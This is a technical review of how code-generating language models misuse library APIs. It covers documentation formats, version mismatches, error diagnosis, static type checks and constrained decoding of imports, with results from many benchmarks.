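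A memory is the more practical remedy for a large model accessed through an API, provided the team has tests. Training suits a team that runs its own small model and uses the same library heavily, though the team has to repeat some of the training when the library changes.

### Signatures, prose, examples or source code

Without either remedy, a developer still has to choose what to put in the context. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), is an early study of that choice. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 tasks that each need one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They gave StarCoder2-3B, a small and now long-outdated model, different parts of the right document.

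| Added to the prompt | Average tokens | Valid calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.8 |
| Function name | 36 | 52.7 |
| Prose description | 79 | 53.2 |
| Name with required and optional arguments | 53 | 86.8 |
| Description and arguments | 95 | 87.1 |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.8 |

A list of arguments helped far more than prose and took fewer tokens. However, a call counted as valid if its arguments fitted the signature, even if the program did the wrong thing, so a list of arguments would naturally score well. The ndonnx failures show that a lot can still go wrong when the arguments fit.

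Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, that code examples matter most. They tested models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. In each task, the model saw some code and the expected output and had to fill in the missing call. Deleting the examples from the right document lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's scores from 79–90%, depending on the library, to 56–84%.

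But the tasks came from the examples in the documentation, so in these tests the example contained the answer. A fairer version of the test used 133 functions whose documentation showed a different use from the one the task needed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the right document.

| Model | No documentation | Full document | Document without its example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
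| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

Four of the five models did better without the example. The difference was only one or two tasks for the two strongest models, but the weaker two scored 10 to 12 points lower with the example. One task needed the setting `'SAME'`, but the only example used `'VALID'`, so Qwen2.5-Coder 32B wrote `'VALID'`. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model got the call right. Several varied examples can evidently help a model see what to change when a single example would mislead it.

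Zhang and colleagues compared signatures, source code and examples on harder tasks. They gave two models the oracle documentation, that documentation plus the functions' source code, or the four most similar exercises from PriCoder's training data. The table gives pass@1.

| Model | Tasks | Oracle documentation | With source code | Four similar exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | NdonnxEval | 52.6 | 53.3 | 41.9 |
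| Llama 3.1 8B | NdonnxEval | 30.4 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | NumbaEval | 25.0 | 5.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NumbaEval | 13.1 | 5.1 | 17.2 |

Documentation worked better for ndonnx, and examples worked better for numba-cuda. The examples did well given that a retriever had to find them, while the oracle always supplied the right documentation. They may have helped more with numba-cuda because its tasks need more functions per program, and an example shows how to combine them.

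Source code made almost no difference for ndonnx and made results much worse for numba-cuda. It can be long, and it shows how a function works inside, which is mostly irrelevant to calling it. Training on source code was worse still, lowering Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score on NumbaEval from 16.0% to 2.4%.

A sensible default is to give the model each function's signature and a short description that includes any rule about inputs, such as the need for an `ndonnx.Array`. It also makes sense to add several varied examples if they are available, and to include source code only if the documentation is missing.

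### When to leave the documentation out

Documentation helps less with libraries that a model already knows. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave models the correct library pages for two sets of Python problems that mostly use popular libraries. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.7% to 51.2% on one set and from 44.6% to 44.2% on the other. On a harder subset it rose from 20.7% to 27.6%, but the scores there are all multiples of 1/29, so the subset probably has 29 tasks and the gain is two of them.

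Imperfect retrieval can make a model worse at calling functions it already knows. Jain and colleagues tested a retriever that returned a single document, which they made correct half of the time. The share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid fell from 93.7% to 54.6% for functions that appear more than 100 times in a large public collection of code, but rose from 38.6% to 47.9% for functions that appear ten times or fewer.

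They therefore retrieved documentation only when the model seemed to need it. The model first drafted a call, and the system looked up documentation if the drafted function wasn't in the library's index or if the model gave any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With the same poor retriever, 94.2% of GPT-4o's calls to common functions were then valid, as were 55.4% of its calls to rare ones. The index check alone is easy to add to any system.

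Later researchers applied this idea to whole repositories, where the model can use the project's own functions, the surrounding code and similar code elsewhere. *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (2025) concludes that functions the program might call are crucial. Its method has a language model describe the functions a task will probably need, then retrieves the project functions whose descriptions are closest.

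*Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) found no fixed order of usefulness among these sources. It tested all eight combinations on ten tasks with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No source had a significant effect by itself, though some combinations did. With ten tasks, only a very large effect could have been significant, so this is weak evidence against the earlier conclusion.

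Their system, OpenCoder, estimates an uncertainty u between 0 and 1 for each retrieved item, meaning how likely it is to be irrelevant, incomplete or incompatible with the task. It then ranks items by

score = relevance × weight of the source × (1 − u/2),

and discards the lowest 30% from each source. It also generates five programs, runs the tests and returns the first that passes, with up to two attempts at repair if none does.

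GPT-4o-mini solved 18 of 32 tasks with plain retrieval and 25 with OpenCoder. It also solved 25 with a control that ran OpenCoder's tests and repairs but didn't use uncertainty. In both systems, one of the five original programs already passed in 25 tasks, so the repairs added nothing and the improvement came from using the tests to choose among the programs. On ten tasks with incomplete information about the repository, the control solved all of them and OpenCoder solved only four, probably because OpenCoder had filtered out useful material.

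Sah and colleagues also provide a small check on how often code is correct when retrieval is perfect. In 13 tasks, OpenCoder found exactly the project functions that the solution needed, and GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the tests in ten of them.

### Stronger models and agents

None of these experiments tested a frontier model from 2026 or a coding agent. Older models are better suited to the oracle tests because newer ones may have seen ndonnx and numba-cuda in training. A fair test of today's models would need a newer or private library.

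The closest evidence comes from tool calling. In Zhang's AppWorld test, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 46 of 60 tasks when it had exactly the functions it needed. The agent could see the result of each call before making the next, whereas the models in the oracle tests had to write the whole program without running it.

Coding agents have the same advantage, which should help most with mistakes that stop the program. An agent that ran `apply_gain` on an ordinary array would see the message that one input must be an `ndonnx.Array`, and could add the conversion. The program with the sum and mean mixed up runs without error, so an agent would notice the problem only if a test checked the result.

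## Using the right version of a library

The models in the oracle experiments had hardly seen ndonnx or numba-cuda. A model can also fail with a library it knows well if the maintainers have changed the library since the model learned it.

### How a correct memory becomes a wrong import

SciPy, a library for scientific computing, used to offer some of NumPy's functions under its own name. One was `histogram`, which counts how many values fall into each of a series of ranges. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, use the end of this arrangement as an example. SciPy's maintainers removed `histogram` from the main namespace (the names available directly under `scipy`) and told users to call NumPy's function instead:

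```python
from scipy import histogram   # before the change
from numpy import histogram   # after the change
```

The first line worked in older versions of SciPy but stops the program with an error in newer ones. A model that learned the line from older code may still write it. A model can also call a function that is too new for the project. NumPy added `unique_values` in version 2.0.0, released in June 2024, so a program that calls it fails in a project with an earlier version.

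Maintainers also rename functions and change their parameters, so code can import a library successfully but call it incorrectly. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for code to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a charting library. The model set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

Writing for the newest release wouldn't solve the problem, because many projects use older ones. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 dependency files on GitHub and found that a large share of the versions in them were older than the latest release.

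### What models know about old and new versions

Cipollone and colleagues tracked the public functions and classes in 29 versions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They called a function stable if its signature was the same in every version, and evolving if the maintainers had added, removed or altered it. They then tested the memory of 13 models, without tools, on about 124,000 items of three kinds:

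- Completing a call. The model sees code from a real project with one call missing and has to name the function. In most versions of this test, it also gets a description of the function with the name and signature removed.
- Identifying a function. The model gets only the module and a description.
- Recalling a signature. The model gets the function's full name and the library version, and has to write out the parameters.

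The table gives scores out of 100 for the newest model and for the largest open one, averaged over the three libraries.

| Test | GPT-5.5: stable | GPT-5.5: evolving | Qwen3.5-397B: stable | Qwen3.5-397B: evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a call, with description | 91.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Identifying a function | 91.3 | 86.4 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| Recalling a signature | 95.7 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 68.4 |

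The trend across releases is better evidence that models confuse versions than these gaps alone, which could also arise if evolving functions are less common in code. Scores on stable functions stayed flat from the oldest release to the newest, while scores on evolving ones fell. For PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

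A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, doesn't fully explain the decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the benchmark, but all three still did worse on evolving functions, especially in recent releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how little code people had written for the newest versions when the models were trained.

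Adding the library version to the call-completion prompt produced no measurable overall gain. When three of the models could reason before answering, it added only 1.7 to 2.8 points on PyTorch's evolving functions. Reasoning raised scores in general, but the gap still widened towards the newest releases.

Cipollone and colleagues also report that documentation improved call completion by 10 to 20 points. That gain came from the description of the missing function, which indicates what the code needs at that point but not how the function's signature differs between versions. The result is therefore weak evidence that documentation prevents version errors.

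Models seldom mixed up library versions in ordinary calls, and they almost never chose a function that existed only in another version. When GPT-5.5 recalled the full signatures of functions whose parameters had changed, 4% to 6% of the parameters it listed belonged to a different version. When it only had to write a call, the figure was about 2%, probably because most calls leave out the optional parameters.

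### When the documentation contradicts the model's memory

Documentation for the right version can supply what the model lacks, but it may also contradict what the model learned. In an April 2026 study, Ashik and colleagues tested how well models follow the documentation when the two conflict. They collected 270 changes from the release notes of popular Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy, pandas and scikit-learn. The changes were 128 modified functions, 97 new ones, and 45 that the maintainers had removed or marked for removal, each with a recommended replacement.

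All of the changes came from releases after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models tested. The models, which are now old, were three sizes of CodeLlama, three of DeepSeek-Coder, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short example using the changed function. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the full documentation.

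The study's adoption rate is the share of outputs that use the change at least partly, as judged by GPT-5 mini. Its executable rate is the share of those outputs that run without an error in the exact library version. This second rate leaves out outputs that ignored the change, so it makes the models look better than a figure based on all outputs would. The last column below gives that figure, calculated from the study's detailed results.

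| Prompt | Adopted the change (%) | Ran, of those that adopted (%) | Adopted and ran, of all outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6 | 42.6 | 34 |
| With full documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 | 58 |
| With documentation, reasoning and a self-check | 95.1 | 73.9 | 67 |

Even the last column is generous, because a program can run and still give the wrong result.

When the models had only a description, new functions had the lowest executable rate (37.5%), since the models had to guess the parameters. When they had the documentation, modified functions had the lowest rate (58.2%), compared with 63.7% for new functions and 77.2% for replacements. A familiar name probably makes it harder for models to stop calling a function the old way. For GPT-4o mini, the full documentation even reduced working examples for modified functions from 94 to 87 out of 128.

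The self-check prompted the model to compare its code with the documentation, without running the code, and to rewrite it if it found a mistake. Together, the self-check and reasoning beforehand raised the executable rate by 7.5 percentage points, about six of which came from the self-check. Ashik and colleagues report the combined gain as 11.33%, which is relative to the starting rate.

Most of this improvement on new functions came from the four DeepSeek-R1 models. Nearly half of the improvement on modified functions came from CodeLlama-13B, whose executable rate rose from 14% to 64%. A newer model that makes fewer basic mistakes may gain less from checking its own code.

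Even with all this help, 976 of the 2,970 outputs failed. In 195 of them, the model didn't adopt the change. Of those 195, 42.1% omitted the required change, 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. In one case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values` but called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

The other 781 outputs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%. But 47.9% had nothing to do with the change, and many of those were syntax errors. The low executable rates are therefore partly due to weak coding by old models, and current models should avoid many of these errors.

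### Documentation compared with a failed test

GitChameleon 2.0 also tests version-specific code, but with versions that most of the models had probably seen in training. Its 328 tasks cover 26 Python libraries. Each task names a version released between 2014 and 2023 and is based on a documented change that breaks older code. A model may have seen several versions of the library, so it has to write code for the requested one, and the tests run its code with that version.

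Misra and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and earlier. The best result without help was 51.2%, from OpenAI's o1. They then tried two kinds of help. In one, a retriever supplied the three most relevant pages of documentation. In the other, if a model's first answer was wrong, they gave it the error from a visible test and let it correct its code. A separate set of hidden tests determined the score.

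| Model | Version named only (%) | With retrieved documentation (%) | After test feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |

Test feedback helped all four models more than documentation did. Across all the models tested, the highest score with documentation was 59.4% (Claude Sonnet 4), and the highest with test feedback was 70.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

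The comparison is somewhat unfair to documentation, because the retriever found only about half the relevant pages. The tests may also have revealed some answers. In the seaborn task, the error message names both correct parameters, which ordinary error messages often don't do.

Newer scores on GitChameleon 2.0 don't appear to be available. Today's models would probably do much better, since GPT-5.5 scored 86.1 on LibEvoBench's evolving functions, compared with 71.7 for GPT-4.1.

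### Which versions models choose

Developers starting a new project have to choose library versions, and they often accept whatever the model writes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. When asked to put a version number beside each import, the models did so for 27% to 95% of library uses, depending on the model. When asked for a separate `requirements.txt` file, the usual place to list a Python project's packages, they gave versions for only 6% to 59%.

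The models mostly chose old, popular releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the version numbers they gave for the requests library, which fetches web pages. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. About 11% of the resolved versions in the import comments didn't exist on PyPI. For example, several models wrote 4.8.0 for the image library OpenCV, whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

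With version numbers beside the imports, only 20% to 63% of the programs installed and passed a static type check (an automatic check of the code without running it). Installation was the most common point of failure. Many older packages need `distutils`, a module that Python dropped in version 3.12, the version used for the main tests. An old library version can therefore suit the code but fail to install on Python 3.12. On a second set of tasks, the versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose passed this check 91% of the time with Python 3.10 and 34% with Python 3.12.

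Between 37% and 56% of the tasks included at least one library version with a known security vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff. However, the study covered only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rate for all libraries would be lower.

The figure also includes versions that no model specified, because Wang and colleagues counted the newest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version. This rule is probably largely why Django 6.0.1 is the most frequent vulnerable version in their results, since most of the models were trained on data that ended before its release.

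Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference. Looking up a safe version of each library and putting it in the prompt worked much better. The table shows the effect on five of the models. The last three columns come from 724 BigCodeBench tasks that have tests.

| Model | Tasks with a vulnerable version: own choice (%) | Safe version supplied (%) | Tests passed: own choice (%) | Safe version supplied (%) | Safe version and signatures (%) |
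|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2 | 10.9 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 45.9 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 41.9 | 43.8 |

For the last column, the researchers extracted the signatures from the exact version of each library and used BM25 to add the 20 that best matched the question. Across the ten models, adding these signatures changed the share of programs that passed the installation and type check by −1.1 to +2.4 points, and the share that passed the tests by −4.0 to +1.9 points.

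Wang and colleagues give two likely reasons for this small effect. A question describes a goal, often without naming the functions needed, so a word-matching search returns signatures that are related but not useful. The signatures may also conflict with the library version the model learned in training.

There were also few errors left for signatures to fix, because 79% to 92% of the models' programs already passed the installation and type check once the models had a safe version. Many of the remaining test failures probably came from faulty logic. When GPT-5.4's programs passed the check with the model's own versions but then failed a test, 57% of the failures were wrong results rather than crashes.

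### From the installed version to a working program

These results support a fixed procedure that the harness can carry out without relying on the model's memory.

1. Read the installed version. In Python, the harness can ask the environment directly, using the package name (`pillow`, not `PIL`):

```python
from importlib.metadata import version
from inspect import signature
import numpy

version("numpy")             # the installed version
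signature(numpy.histogram)   # the signature in that version
```

2. Retrieve the documentation for that version. The harness should do this automatically, because a model may not realise that it needs to look anything up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch prompts that each named a version, and it never used the tool. If the documentation is missing, the installed code can replace it. CrossCoder, a system described by Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, reads a project's dependency files, indexes the source code of those exact versions, and retrieves the parts relevant to the task. On VersionExec, their set of 316 tasks to run under older and newer versions of 13 libraries, they report that this worked better than retrieving the official documentation.

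3. Pin the version, which means recording it exactly, as in `scipy==1.15.0`, so that every later installation uses the same one. An existing project should normally keep the version it has. For a new project, the harness should choose a version that supports the project's Python and has no known vulnerability, using a vulnerability database. Replacing a vulnerable version can be a larger job. Of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions that Wang and colleagues found, only 63 had a safe release with the same major version number (the first part, as in the 2 of 2.31.0). Moving to a new major version often breaks existing calls, so the harness then has to retrieve the documentation again.

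4. Run the program and its tests with the pinned version, and give any error back to the model. Without tests, a function that still accepts the old call but now behaves differently would go unnoticed.

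## Finding wrong imports and invalid calls

When a program crashes, Python prints an error message, but it often describes only a symptom, so the developer or the model still has to work out the cause.

### What the error messages mean

In these examples, `im` is the 800 by 600 picture from the earlier task, opened with Pillow, and the aim is still to halve its width.

| Mistake | Code | Message | Likely cause |
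|---|---|---|---|
| Missing module | `from Pillow import Image` | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'Pillow'` | The model wrote the package name instead of the import name, `PIL` |
| Missing function | `from PIL import resize` | `ImportError: cannot import name 'resize' from 'PIL'` | `resize` belongs to each image, not to the module |
| Missing method | `im.resize_width(400)` | `AttributeError: … has no attribute 'resize_width'` | The model invented a plausible name |
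| Invented parameter | `im.resize(width=400)` | `TypeError: … got an unexpected keyword argument 'width'` | The model guessed the parameter, perhaps from another library |
| Wrong type | `im.resize(400)` | `TypeError: 'int' object is not iterable` | `size` has to be a pair of numbers |
| Wrong function | `im.crop((0, 0, 400, 600))` | None | The result has the right size but has lost half the picture |

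Running `pip install Pillow` wouldn't fix the first error, because Pillow is already installed and is imported as `PIL`. The same message appears when a package is missing, when a newer version has moved the module, and when the model made the name up. A developer should find out which cause applies before installing anything.

Some mistakes cause an error only later in the program:

```python
small = im.thumbnail((400, 600))
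small.save("photo_narrow.jpg")
```

Python stops at the second line with `AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'save'`, but the mistake is in the first. `thumbnail` changes the image in place and returns `None`, so `small` is `None`. In a large program the two lines could be in different files. If an error message contains `NoneType`, it is usually best to trace the value back to the call that produced it.

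The obvious fix is to save `im` instead of `small`. The program then runs, but the picture is 400 by 300, because `thumbnail` keeps the proportions. The error message revealed only the first mistake.

### How common the mistakes are

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench, three sets of Python tasks that need libraries. It reports that 8.1% to 40% of responses used a library feature that doesn't exist. That range is only a rough guide, because the paper's detailed results for the three smallest models run from 5.4% to 22.2%, which starts below 8.1%.

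Their definition also covers more than invented names, because they counted any response that stopped with one of four errors: a missing module, a name that Python couldn't import, a missing attribute or a type error. Two of their examples, `tf.Session()` and `from sklearn.externals import joblib`, worked in older versions of TensorFlow and scikit-learn. A third, `numpy_indexed`, is a real package that the test environment presumably lacked. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists how to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary mistakes as an open problem. The difference matters because an outdated call needs the current name, a missing package needs installing, and an invented function needs replacing.

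With libraries that change quickly, models mostly get real names wrong rather than inventing new ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 programs by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. The programs used LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, three frameworks for building applications on language models. At least one import problem appeared in 84 of the programs, and there were 228 problems in total.

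| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | `from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI`, which is now in `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | Code that uses AutoGen without `import autogen` |
| Invented import | 28 | `from openai import OpenAIGym` |
| Outdated import | 17 | `import openai` instead of `from openai import OpenAI` |
| Unused import | 11 | `import requests` in a program that never uses it |

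Only about one problem in eight was an invention. The 84% rate would probably be much lower for stable libraries such as NumPy, and the unused imports only add clutter.

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied mistakes that developers blamed on AI. They found 230 commits (saved changes to a project) that fixed such mistakes and 453 exchanges in shared ChatGPT conversations that pointed one out. They also interviewed 20 users of AI coding tools. Five of the 87 problem types in their taxonomy concern imports and calls.

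| Problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 |
| Missing import | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong import or namespace | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong function for the job | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Misused real functions were as common as invented ones, with 68 cases each. Invented functions were more common in the conversations, where developers were still trying the code out. In the commits, there were 24 cases of misuse and 15 of invention, probably because an invented name fails at once, while a misused function can go unnoticed until after the code is committed. In one commit, a developer explained that Copilot had called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`, and both functions exist. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but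 that library uses 20 for the letter T.

These counts don't measure how often models make such mistakes, since the researchers searched only for mistakes that were admitted, and the commits end in October 2025.

Coding agents still make import errors even though they can run their code. In *No More Import Errors*, Kitsios, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of eight agents in which import errors were the most common category, with 1,515 cases, or 23% of all errors. In their own experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote invalid imports in 18 of 103 Java tests and 8 of 323 Python tests.

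*FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, that extended software in stages, with hidden tests checking each stage. In 228 of 1,304 failed stages, the agent's code didn't compile with those tests. Mismatched interfaces, such as missing names or wrong parameter types, caused 61.4% of these compilation failures, or about 11% of all failed stages. For 44.1% of the missing names, the right name appeared in the specification for that stage, so the agent didn't have to remember it.

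### Imports are the hardest names to complete

DELULU, the benchmark of 1,951 completions by Erfanian and colleagues, measures how well models avoid mistakes that look convincing. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet took real code from GitHub and wrote a false version of one piece, changing a single name to introduce one of the benchmark's four types of mistake.
2. Four other models judged the real and false versions. The researchers kept the pairs that misled some of these judges and searched for more code like them.
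3. They ran both versions in an isolated container. The real one had to work, and the false one had to stop with the error that matched its type.
4. Three experts reviewed the 1,957 pairs that remained, rejecting 6 and editing 207.

The tested models had to fill in the gap using the code before and after it. The best of 11 open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, filled 84.5% of the gaps with code that worked. Its success rate was 77.1% for imports and between 85.1% and 90.6% for every other type of gap. A model can often find the right variable name in the surrounding code, but it usually has to recall an import path from memory. All 11 models are old by late 2026, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so these results would overstate how often models fail on ordinary code.

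### Checking imports and types without running the code

The cheapest check is to look up every import in the installed environment. Python can do this directly:

```python
from importlib.util import find_spec

find_spec("Pillow")   # None, so the import would fail
find_spec("PIL")      # finds the installed module
```

The harness must run this check in the project's own environment, because a developer's machine may have different packages installed. `find_spec` confirms only that the module exists, so the harness must also check that the module contains the imported name. Kitsios and colleagues read these names from the library's files without running them. Their method misses modules written in C and names that a library creates while it runs, so this kind of check can reject a valid import.

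*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) extends the idea to methods and constants. It parses the code into a tree and looks up each name in the official documentation. In a preliminary test on Android code, it did better than a language model acting as a judge.

A type checker goes further by working out what kind of value each variable holds. Mypy and Pyright do this for Python, using the types that libraries declare. With Pillow's types available, Pyright should catch every mistake in the first table except `crop`. It should also catch the `thumbnail` bug, because Pillow declares that `thumbnail` returns nothing.

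Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well such checks find programs that fail when run. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really fail, and recall is the share of failing programs that the check flags:

precision = true alarms / all alarms

recall = true alarms / all failing programs

The table shows the results for programs written by GPT-4. The "grammar" is a set of rules the researchers built from the libraries' documentation. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, whether the code would run.

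| Check | DS-1000: precision | DS-1000: recall | ODEX: precision | ODEX: recall | BigCodeBench: precision | BigCodeBench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Mypy | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grammar | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The paper's abstract says that static tools detect 16% to 70% of all errors. Pyright's recall on ODEX was higher, at 0.82, but this is the least useful result in the table. About 43% of GPT-4's ODEX programs failed when run, so flagging programs at random would match Pyright's precision of 0.43. Pyright's recall was high because it flagged about four programs in five, whether they worked or not. Miranda-Pena and colleagues explain that many ODEX answers return nothing, which the type checkers treat as an error.

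Pyright did better on DS-1000, where 23% of GPT-4's programs failed and half of Pyright's alarms were correct. Its best overall result was on Claude 3's DS-1000 programs, with a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.70. A team could probably reduce false alarms by acting only on Pyright's reports of missing imports, unknown attributes and invalid arguments, though the study didn't test this.

For the four kinds of library error alone, Pyright's recall ranged from 0.14, for GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench, to 0.85, for Claude 3 on DS-1000.

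### Why static checks have a ceiling

Miranda-Pena and colleagues then inspected 200 library errors from each benchmark by hand. They recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the alarm was for the right reason, and whether a better static tool could have found the error.

| Benchmark | Flagged (%) | Flagged for the right reason (%) | Could be caught in principle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
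| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

Static tools can't catch every error because some errors depend on facts that the code doesn't contain. A static tool can determine that a variable holds a table, but not that a filter will leave the table empty or that one column mixes numbers with text. Other errors come from the request. In some BigCodeBench tasks, the prompt describes a function that handles a "Dataset", and the model writes code that would work on a pandas table but fails because the test passes in a NumPy array.

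Unclear requests of this kind account for over 30% of the sampled errors on ODEX and BigCodeBench, and faulty tests account for another 3% to 7%. The 48.5% ceiling for BigCodeBench is therefore partly due to the benchmark itself, and static tools might do better in a project with clear specifications.

The gap between the second and third columns shows how much the tools could improve. Most of that improvement involves following data through a program. In pandas, for example, averaging one selected column gives a different type of result from averaging two, and current tools often fail to track the difference. Library authors' type declarations can also be too loose. `np.random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its declared types don't include the number of dimensions, so a list of pairs passes the type check.

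The researchers sampled only programs that stopped with an error, so even the ceiling excludes wrong but valid calls such as `crop`, the mistake that matters most for the picture task.

### Blocking invalid names as the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents invalid names instead of finding them afterwards. Kitsios and colleagues apply it to imports in four steps:

1. A program lists every valid import in the installed environment, which comes to around 100,000 for a popular project.
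2. When the model starts a line with `import` or `from`, the constraint switches on.
3. At each token, the system sets a mask M(t) to 1 if the token t can continue at least one valid import, and to 0 otherwise. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them:

   P′(t) = P(t) × M(t) / Σ P(u) × M(u)

   where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.
4. The system picks the most likely remaining token and repeats until the line ends.

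In one example, a model wrote `from django.db.migrations import serialize` and assigned a probability of 0.77 to ending the line there. That module has no name `serialize`, so the mask blocked the line break and the model had to continue to a longer name that exists.

This simple version can make the model repeat imports. In a test for the mathematics library SymPy, the model tried to import NumPy, which the project didn't have. The constraint applies only after the word `import`, so the model kept writing `import`, was blocked from adding NumPy, and imported the same SymPy module again until it ran out of tokens. Kitsios and colleagues call this an import streak.

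Choosing the most likely token at each step can leave the model with only unlikely names to import. Beam search fixes this by following the two most likely continuations for several tokens before choosing. Suppose the model gives `import` a probability of 0.97 and `from` 0.03, but the best valid name has a probability of only 0.01 after `import` and 0.9 after `from`. The products are 0.0097 and 0.027, so beam search chooses `from`.

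They also added a lookup that corrects the path, without needing the constraint, if the model imports a class that exists in another package.

The full method was tested by having Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B generate software tests in Python and Java. Without help, the models made import errors in 6% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model, the language and the type of test. The full method eliminated these errors. Adding relevant imports to the prompt left 45% of them unresolved, and up to three rounds of repair left 43%. LIBRO, an older method that looks up the classes a test uses and writes the imports itself, left 10%. It doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it is more practical for closed models.

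Valid imports made less difference to the final result. Only 14% of the tests that had failed on an import became correct, which raised the overall share of correct tests by one to four percentage points in seven of eight settings. Most of the others then failed for another reason, such as a missing attribute, a wrong type or a failed assertion.

Closed models can still benefit if a small local model writes the imports. With constrained imports from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.2 produced 50 correct Java tests out of 103, up from 47 when it wrote everything itself. The gains in the other three settings were also small, and Kitsios and colleagues don't claim that differences of this size are statistically significant.

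Constraining whole calls is harder. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used their documentation grammar to restrict three small models to real functions and parameters. Library errors fell in six of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the share of correct programs also fell in six of nine. The grammar was incomplete. For example, it rejected the valid type `tf.int32` because the documentation didn't list it.

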